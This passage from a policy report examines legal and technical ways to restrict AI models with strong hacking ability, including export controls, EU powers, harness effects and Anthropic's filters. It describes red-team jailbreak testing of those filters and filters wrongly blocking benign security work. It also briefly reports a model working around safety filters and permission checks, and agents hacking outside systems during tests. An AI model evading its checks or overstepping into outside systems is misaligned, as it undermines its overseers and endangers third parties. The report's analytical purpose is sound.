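Governments and developers have some influence over the waiting time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while selected security partners tested the model, but only for two weeks. Moonshot says it does not want its open-weight models to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle does not bind other developers, but a company that kept to it would have to wait longer if American companies released their models later. China also proposed in October to ban exports of technology for generating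 malware with AI and to restrict exports of automated tools for finding vulnerabilities, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. If China adopted these controls and applied them to downloadable weights, the supply of substitutes could shrink considerably.

### Weaker models in a better harness

Any test of a model's hacking ability also tests the harness around it. Riegler and colleagues argue that the capability comes from the model and harness together, so a government that restricts the model controls only one component. They see the June suspension as an example of this mistake, because the Amazon finding described a model with a particular prompt and task, and there was no agreed way to work out how much each contributed.

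Their best evidence comes from AgentFlow, a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. On 89 tasks that required typing commands to a computer, the success rate ranged from 20% with the worst of the publicly ranked harnesses to 80% with the best. The researchers then had a program repeatedly revise the harness around an open-weight model, and used the result to search a web browser for flaws. It found ten zero-days, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker break out of the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The search took a week on 192 specialised processors, which a criminal group could afford but a teenager could not.

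Riegler and colleagues also did a small case study. They put a tiny model, with 1.2 billion parameters, into a set of conventional security tools, and the combination found all nine flaws they had planted in a short program. Without the handmade parts, the model could not trigger any of them. They had refined the tools on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would work on other software. The experiment does show how testers can credit a model with work that ordinary tools did.

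Defenders report the same thing. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, attributes its sudden success at finding flaws mainly to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

The harness argument against restriction is weaker than it looks, because a good harness also improves the withheld model and so may not narrow the gap between that model and an open one. It can still make the open model good enough for an attacker, since breaking into a poorly defended company does not require the best model. Building a good harness also takes skill. Riegler and colleagues concede that the typical attacker lacks this skill, but reply that the policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have it, and that harnesses become widely available once someone publishes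 them. The first point overlooks the main benefit of restricting consumer products, which is that it hinders people with few resources most. The second point is stronger, as the spread of the ARTEX framework shows.

Riegler and colleagues note that a developer can measure only what its own prompts and harness bring out, so a more skilled outsider may exceed its result. They think whoever assembles and controls a complete system should have a duty to assess it, a role that the European Union's AI Act does not clearly cover. They acknowledge that attackers would ignore this duty, which is meant to give regulators and buyers accurate figures. They also acknowledge that withholding a model is a sensible precaution if its developer cannot know what others will get out of it. They conclude that restricting access is "necessary but not sufficient".

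### What a delay is worth

Restricting a model is useful if defenders spend the delay fixing flaws, even though a rival may match the model within weeks and anyone can download its equal within about half a year. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

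How much a delay helps depends on the speed of fixing. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share they have fixed after *t* months is

1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

A delay of a given length helps far more when defenders fix flaws quickly. In an example with invented figures, a substitute arrives after 6 months. If defenders fix half the remaining flaws every 3 months, 75% are gone by then. If they need 12 months to fix half, only 29% are gone.

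The restriction itself may determine which case applies, because fixing could slow from the faster rate to the slower one if defenders lose the model as well as attackers. To compare the outcomes, suppose there are 1,000 flaws that only a model of this class can find, and count one "flaw-month" for each month a flaw stays open while attackers have such a model.

| Policy | Flaws open after 6 months | Total flaw-months of exposure |
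|---|---|---|
| No restriction: attackers have the model from the start, and defenders halve the flaws every 3 months | 250 | 4,330 |
| Restriction on the public only: defenders keep the model and the faster rate | 250 | 1,080 |
| Restriction on everyone, lifted after 6 months: the slower rate until then, the faster rate afterwards | 707 | 3,060 |
| Restriction on everyone, lifted after 12 months | 707 | 5,750 |

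A restriction that lets defenders keep their model cuts the exposure by three-quarters. One that slows defenders down still helps a little if it ends when attackers get their substitute, because attackers cannot find the flaws before then. If it continues, attackers can use their substitute while defenders are still working slowly. With these figures, a restriction that slows defenders does more harm than good if it lasts longer than about eight and a half months.

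The example leaves out several things that would change the totals. Programmers keep adding new flaws, attackers have other ways in, a rival model may arrive well before the six months are over, and users take time to install each fix. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn argues that AI can now find and repair flaws quickly enough and that deploying the repairs is the hard part. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to schedule downtime for its equipment first.

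Publishing a fix before users can install it may help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to produce working exploits for six releases of Firefox. Each exploit cost about $1,000 to produce and required a single click by the victim.

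## Legal powers and who could enforce them

Restricting a model with strong hacking skills keeps those skills scarce for perhaps half a year, so a legal power that takes two years to use helps little. The third premise therefore requires an authority that can act against the company running the product within days or weeks, on grounds that would hold up in court. Congress has not passed a law for this purpose, so American officials have had to rely on older statutes. The European Union has a newer law that fits better but applies only within its own market.

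| Power | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Speed | Appeal | Could it take a consumer product offline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | A risk to national security from an export | The company that supplies the item | Hours | Narrow | Only for foreigners, unless the company cannot tell them apart |
| US consumer protection law | An unfair or deceptive practice | The company | Months or years, less with an injunction | Federal courts | Yes, through an injunction or settlement |
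| US computer crime law | A break-in, an attempt or damage | The attacker | After the act | Criminal trial and appeal | No |
| California and New York laws | Failure to publish, report or follow a safety plan | Large developers | After an investigation | State courts | No |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the act or a serious systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models | Probably weeks or months | EU courts | Yes, within the EU |

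### How US export control reaches an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of dual-use items. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations.

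The act, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), defines an export as either sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the country. The second kind, called a deemed export, made the June order so broad. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons, so even a passport check would have misclassified some users. For example, a German student in Boston with a green card was free to use Fable 5 under the order.

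BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items that any exporter can consult. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it issued a public rule. HSF Kramer notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received one last year.

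Lutnick used the same instrument in June but did not name a buyer. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence for supply "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Wilfully violating such a requirement can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. The 2021 text of the act also sets a civil fine of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each foreign user had counted as a separate violation, Anthropic could have faced $3 billion in civil fines for 10,000 users.

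Applying for a licence was not a realistic option. Section 744.22 of the regulations, one of the rules Lutnick cited, requires officials to review applications with "a presumption of denial", according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Congress has urged the department to decide applications within 30 days, but the suspension was shorter than that.

### The argument that the Fable order exceeded the law

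Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that the letter cited. The first is the part of the 2018 act on "emerging and foundational technologies", which allows interim controls, including by individual letter, on technology that the government has identified as essential to national security. Several departments must identify the technology together, through a process that includes a public comment period.

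BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He may be right that the letter needed no review, since the act explicitly allows interim controls of this kind. But those controls apply to technology that the departments have already identified. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, which suggests that the departments had not identified models.

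The second ground, section 744.22, has no such process. BIS may require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Such a requirement would cover users with no apparent link to those services, such as a British bank's security team.

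Neither ground fully supports the order. The provision on emerging technology could support a worldwide control, but it first requires a process that seems not to have taken place. The provision on military intelligence works immediately but covers only a short list of countries.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on the company's servers and only an answer travels to Canada. BIS told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to such access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

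The same problem arises for foreigners inside the United States, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology. The essay also draws a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute most programs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A user of Fable 5 sees even less of the underlying technology than someone with a copy of a program.

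Anthropic might also have relied on an exemption for published software. A license was needed only if giving access to a model counts as releasing it, and in that case Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which looks rather like publication. But Anthropic would have had to argue that it had published a model whose weights it keeps secret and whose terms of use exclude some countries.

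Another exemption protects "informational materials", such as books, films and news, from the president's separate sanctions powers. The 2018 act extends this protection to export controls. Section 4813(b) forbids the department to control any item that those sanctions powers could not reach, and section 4817(b)(4) repeats the limit for emerging technology. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks these sections when it treats the exemption as a limit on sanctions powers alone. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on the exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

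### The administration's case

The government never had to defend the order in court, so some of its best arguments come from outside scholars. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework at least "facially plausible". He distinguishes three things an order could control: the model's weights, its answers and access to it.

Model weights are legally the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but users of Fable 5 never receive them. An order limited to the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some who were needed to repair the safeguards.

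The argument that a model's answers are exports is stronger against a consumer product. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. A working exploit that Fable 5 sends to a customer abroad might therefore be an export in its own right. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so this theory can justify a ban on all access only if the filters cannot reliably stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein thinks the department would have to defend its ban as a precaution against such failures. The legal question would then depend, like the policy question, on how reliable the filters are. That is disputed, and the government's own testers had reportedly found the filters strong. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

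The administration could also argue that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, and it is hard to see why a single question from a Canadian lawyer should count as a transfer of the model.

The act's statement of policy partly supports each side. It lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers that export controls should address. It also calls for the government to consider the economic effects fully before imposing controls, and notes that one country's controls are generally less effective when other countries widely supply the same item. The department must have a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign item makes a control ineffective. Congress thus wrote into the law a version of the second premise, that attackers lack a close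 substitute.

On balance, the objections are stronger for ordinary users. Commerce could probably have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights to China, but its power to stop a Canadian from chatting with Fable 5 is doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt if it became law. Even then, export controls could not directly restrict Americans' use, and a company that could check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans.

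### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to strike down the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the 2018 act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

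No judge ruled on any of this. Anthropic was best placed to sue but chose to negotiate. Legion dropped its case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

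Another obstacle for future challengers is that the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to ask a court to overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. Challengers can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue that an order was merely unreasonable. The act also keeps licence applications and decisions confidential, so competitors and customers may not learn how the department interprets its powers.

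Anthropic's lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain label suggest that judges could disagree about how far to defer to the government. In September the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's justification for the label and related orders, "The record is slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But that same month a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That court would also have heard an appeal in Legion's case. But a judge might well defer less when the government interferes with what private customers buy than when it buys software for its own military.

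Anthropic gave in to the June order before a court could examine it, so the order remains an untested precedent. A power of doubtful legality can still be effective if companies comply before it is challenged in court. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were concerned about the government's willingness to intervene.

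### Consumer protection law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its power covers chat apps and coding agents, whether their users are American or foreign. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

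Deception is the simpler theory. If a company tells customers that its safeguards stop dangerous hacking when it knows they often fail, the FTC can argue that the claim was deceptive. But the usual remedy is to correct the claim. A company that admits its safeguards are weak would be hard to accuse of deception, even though its product would be just as dangerous.

To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The last requirement resembles the fifth premise, that the gain from a restriction exceeds the loss. A court would have to weigh the hacking risk against everything people use the product for. The FTC would also have to address the criminal's role in causing the injury. The victim may never have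 been the AI company's customer, as when a thief uses a coding agent to help steal a patient's records.

The FTC has tried to hold an AI company responsible for what its users might do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving people the means to produce fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering that function. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. That reversal makes it harder for the commission to argue that a general-purpose model is illegal because some customers misuse it.

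FTC cases are slow unless the company settles. The company can contest a subpoena and appeal a final order to a federal appeals court. In urgent cases, the FTC can ask a judge for a preliminary injunction, but it needs evidence that it is likely to win. The FTC probably has more influence through settlements, which can require a company to change a product without a ruling that the product was unlawful. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and lead it to change how it designs its models.

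### Criminal law against computer intrusion

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who break into computers or deliberately damage them. It applies equally whether they used a frontier model, an open-weight model or a script they wrote themselves. Prosecutors can charge an attempt, so they don't always have to wait for damage, but they still need a suspect. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409's instruction to prioritise AI-assisted crime also covers the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, and has no deadline.

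The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not restrict AI products. It lets some victims sue the attacker, but it explicitly rules out lawsuits under that provision for negligent software design. To convict an AI company of aiding a crime, prosecutors would have to prove that it meant to help. If the company runs filters and closes the accounts of suspected criminals, that is good evidence that it had no such intent.

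Even the line between permitted and forbidden access can be unclear. The thief in the online shop, who counts through invoice numbers, resembles Andrew Auernheimer, who helped collect about 114,000 email addresses from the telephone company AT&T in 2010. A program guessed the ID numbers of iPads and sent them to a public web address, which returned the owners' email addresses. A jury convicted him, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The judges also noted that the program had not bypassed any password. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research.

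Criminal law therefore places almost no burden on ordinary users, but it does little about attackers in countries that refuse to extradite them. The groups behind ARTEX campaigns and state espionage are often in such countries, and an American prosecution may result only in an indictment and the risk of arrest if they travel abroad.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within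 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, California cannot order a company to withdraw a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the hacking this report covers. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a coding agent through each stage of a break-in may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the damage is enormous.

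New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and this ban would have reached consumer products. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and repeated violations of the act can cost up to $3 million.

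The two laws could still affect a product indirectly. If a company's plan promises not to release a model above some level of hacking ability without certain safeguards, the company breaks the law by releasing one without them. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities as one source of such risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

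The Commission's powers form a rough sequence. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring such measures, it may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

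A provider that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. Providers have a right to be heard and can challenge decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

The EU's AI Act provides a clearer basis for removing a consumer product than anything in American law. It covers American, Chinese and European providers if they supply models in the EU, whatever the user's nationality. The Commission could require a new filter and leave the product on sale, or limit a dangerous model to vetted customers. It could also order Moonshot to stop distributing an open-weight model in Europe, though existing copies would remain. The enforcement process is slow compared with the 90 minutes that Anthropic got in June. The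 act sets no fixed timetable for an evaluation, and open-weight models could easily catch up before a contested evaluation ends.

The Commission's first major cases may concern AI companies' own testing rather than their customers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The plans follow incidents in which both companies' models hacked outside systems during tests. In October, The Next Web summarised a Euronews report that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

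Some lawyers argue that the act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory to see how well it serves its intended purpose. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agent breaks into a real company.

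The Commission has a better argument in the rules on systemic risk, which require providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The companies can reply that these duties apply only to models already on the market. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the agents ran on a released model. Either way, a finding against the companies would more naturally lead to better-isolated tests than to restrictions on the public.

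### The free-speech objection

A new American law would remove many of the problems with export control, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the government told him he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, in May 1999.

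The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore considered the licence requirement a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts accept such rules only with strict procedural protections. The export rules had no adequate limits on officials' discretion, no firm deadline for a final decision and no review by a court. The appeals court withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules before that hearing, so the decision never became binding precedent. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

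Access to a hosted model looks quite different from Bernstein's case. Bernstein wanted to show people his code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells the use of them. The June order did not stop the company from publishing anything about how Fable 5 works. Publishing an attack framework such as ARTEX is a closer parallel, since people can read the code and learn from it. Open-weight models fall in between. Their developers publish a file of billions of numbers, but nobody can read it as an argument, and the *Bernstein* majority expressly declined to rule on code that only machines can read.

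Users have a stronger free-speech claim than the developer. They write questions and receive text, and American law protects the right to receive information as well as to express it. Someone who uses a chat app to understand a statute or draft a political speech loses a means of communication when the government takes the app away. Courts have barely begun to consider this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

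Even if the answers are speech, the government can sometimes regulate what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against websites that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did and left people free to discuss it. Similar reasoning could support a rule requiring developers to block working exploits, although a judge would still ask whether the rule also suppressed legitimate security research. A ban on the whole product would be harder to defend, because it would block millions of harmless conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones.

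The strongest lesson from *Bernstein* is about procedure. The June letter also made access depend on a licence, gave no criteria for getting one, and relied on a statute that largely rules out ordinary judicial review. A law with published standards, short deadlines and a quick court hearing would avoid much of the procedural objection, whatever judges eventually decide about chatbots.

### Whether the agencies can test models

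A regulator that cannot test a model has to rely on the model's developer, a competitor or rumour. In June the warning came from Amazon, and the bureau that acted on it normally deals with the movement of goods and technology. The Commerce Department had its own testers at CAISI, so its main problem was apparently that no procedure required Lutnick to consult them first, rather than a lack of expertise.

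It is less clear whether American agencies could test every important model. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 gives agencies new work but no new money, and does not specify what resources they will have for technical tasks such as designing the hacking tests. Earlier agreements gave CAISI's parent agency access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they did not cover every frontier developer or require the results to be public. The FTC can subpoena a company's internal test results, but its staff are mainly lawyers and economists. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive incident reports, a task that does not require running a model.

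Britain's AISI can test the strongest models before their release, but only by agreement with developers, and it cannot order them to withdraw a model. The tests are also slow to prepare. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy network.

The European Commission combines testing and enforcement in its AI Office. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants as well as technical specialists. The office oversees general-purpose models from every company that supplies the EU market, for all kinds of systemic risk. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so it could hire some of the people who already do this for governments and developers.

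## Filters and weaker fallback models

The European Commission could order a company to add a filter to a dangerous product and leave the product on sale. That would be much better for the public than a ban, if the fourth premise holds and the filter can stop dangerous uses without stopping other uses. Claude Fable 5 is a good test case, because Mythos 5 is the same model without the hacking filter.

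### How a request is checked

Suppose someone pastes the online shop's invoice code into Claude and asks for a script that counts through the invoice numbers and saves every page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two checks. The first is a probe, which screens all traffic for signs of hacking by monitoring the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. If the probe flags a conversation, a second AI model trained to recognise harmful hacking requests checks it too, and the two results together determine whether to block.

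The checks cover everything Fable reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. They can also interrupt an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the same request in the chat app and the coding agent. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model replied. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. The developer interface doesn't switch models automatically unless the customer sets this up, so a program that isn't prepared for a block gets no answer.

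Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards but may still write the script. The filter therefore limits an attacker to what Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, can do. That limit makes a large difference on hard tasks. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 stages towards a working exploit, and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56.

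After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that the filter is meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
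| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic moved one of these boundaries in September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but not the object code of finished programs. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a clever way to guess whether a user is a defender, although it works less well for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

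### Refusals, training data and limits on tools

Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports how well this works without the filters. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds written safety instructions, the model avoided helping with 99.5% of harmful requests and refused only 0.34% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Through the developer interface, without those instructions, it avoided helping with 94.7% of harmful requests. The figure for Fable 5 was 96.9%, so refusals can weaken from one version to the next.

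Those results cover 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs. In many of them the request itself reveals the harm, but a request to test a login page doesn't. The model can ask whether the user has permission, but it cannot check the answer, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, a model released in July. A separate filter cannot check permission either, but the developer can set it to block these requests whether or not the user has permission, and can retrain it within weeks without changing the model.

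Removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, may leave much of a model's hacking ability intact, because that ability seems to come with skill at programming. Anthropic says Opus 5 is a general-purpose model that it did not specifically train for hacking, yet it produced working exploits in 131 of 250 trials against known flaws in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's defences absent. Removal would also leave no stronger version to give to vetted defenders.

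A company could instead block a coding agent from scanning networks or stop it after an hour. This would hinder long attacks, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's typical 15-hour run through the Zero Energy network. But programmers also want agents that work for hours, and customers of the developer interface can supply their own tools. The company would also have to enforce the limits outside the model, because the model might bypass them. In fewer than 0.01% of internally monitored tasks, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks switched off.

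### What Anthropic's percentages measure

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers biology and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. As The Hacker News (2026) notes, it also includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on how many sessions the filters wrongly disrupted. But it is an average over all users, and a security analyst may trigger the filters every day even if someone who writes letters never does.

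In Anthropic's own tests at launch, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic also ran a wider set of hacking evaluations with the filters set to block instead of switching models, and Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the filters in those evaluations, so they show what would happen to a careless attacker.

The figure for the revised filter, trained after the Amazon finding, is much narrower because it covers only attempts that use the technique in Amazon's report, not all jailbreaks or other attacks. CyberScoop quoted it as "99.9%", which would mean the filter lets through one attempt in 1,000. Anthropic now gives it as "over 99%", which could mean nearly ten. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind either figure. A filter trained on a known technique should score high on that technique,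 so the result is evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem but little evidence of how well the filter would stop new techniques.

Anthropic did not estimate how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the revised filter would flag. Some users soon complained that coding was more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that some routine coding requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 while the company worked on the problem.

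In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of its coding agent about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the hacking filter. Part of that drop comes from the new permission to search source code, not from better accuracy. Anthropic's billing rules suggest that the hacking filter still makes more mistakes than the others. The company charges for some requests that its other filters block before any answer appears, because those filters have the lowest false-alarm rates. It does not charge for requests that the hacking filter blocks at that stage.

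Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, gives a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the tasks may be ones the filters are meant to catch. Even with its filters, Fable 5.1 outscored Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. This supports an argument Zvi Mowshowitz made in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without strict filters, so the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time rather than fall back to it 5% of the time.

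### Outside tests and wrongly blocked work

Someone with enough skill and time can evade any filter, so a filter should be judged by how much of each an attacker needs. Before Fable 5 launched, no tester found a universal jailbreak, and one firm tried 30 publicly known techniques on single requests without success.

AISI had more success with its own techniques. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that within a few hours the institute got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it could also get Fable 5 to take several harmful steps in a row, though it did not complete a long attack. The institute cautioned that these were interim results from a short test and that the time it needed did not measure the filters' relative strength. The results still show that resistance to well-known techniques is weak evidence of resistance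 to a capable specialist.

Anthropic hired three firms to test Fable 5.1 before its release in September. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions its testers got a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, but never from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from two of 200 questions. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic paid for the tests and published the results itself, and a state could spend far longer than 74 hours.

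All of these tests looked for attacks that the filters missed, and none measured how much harmless work the filters blocked. Anthropic has measured this by taking security conversations from older models, having an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checking how many the filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The method is reasonable, but it counts a block as wrong whenever one AI model blocks a conversation that another labelled purely defensive, and that label could be mistaken.

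The evidence from users is mostly individual complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign in its published categories, so at least some of those transfers were errors by the company's own definition.

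### Why most flags are false alarms

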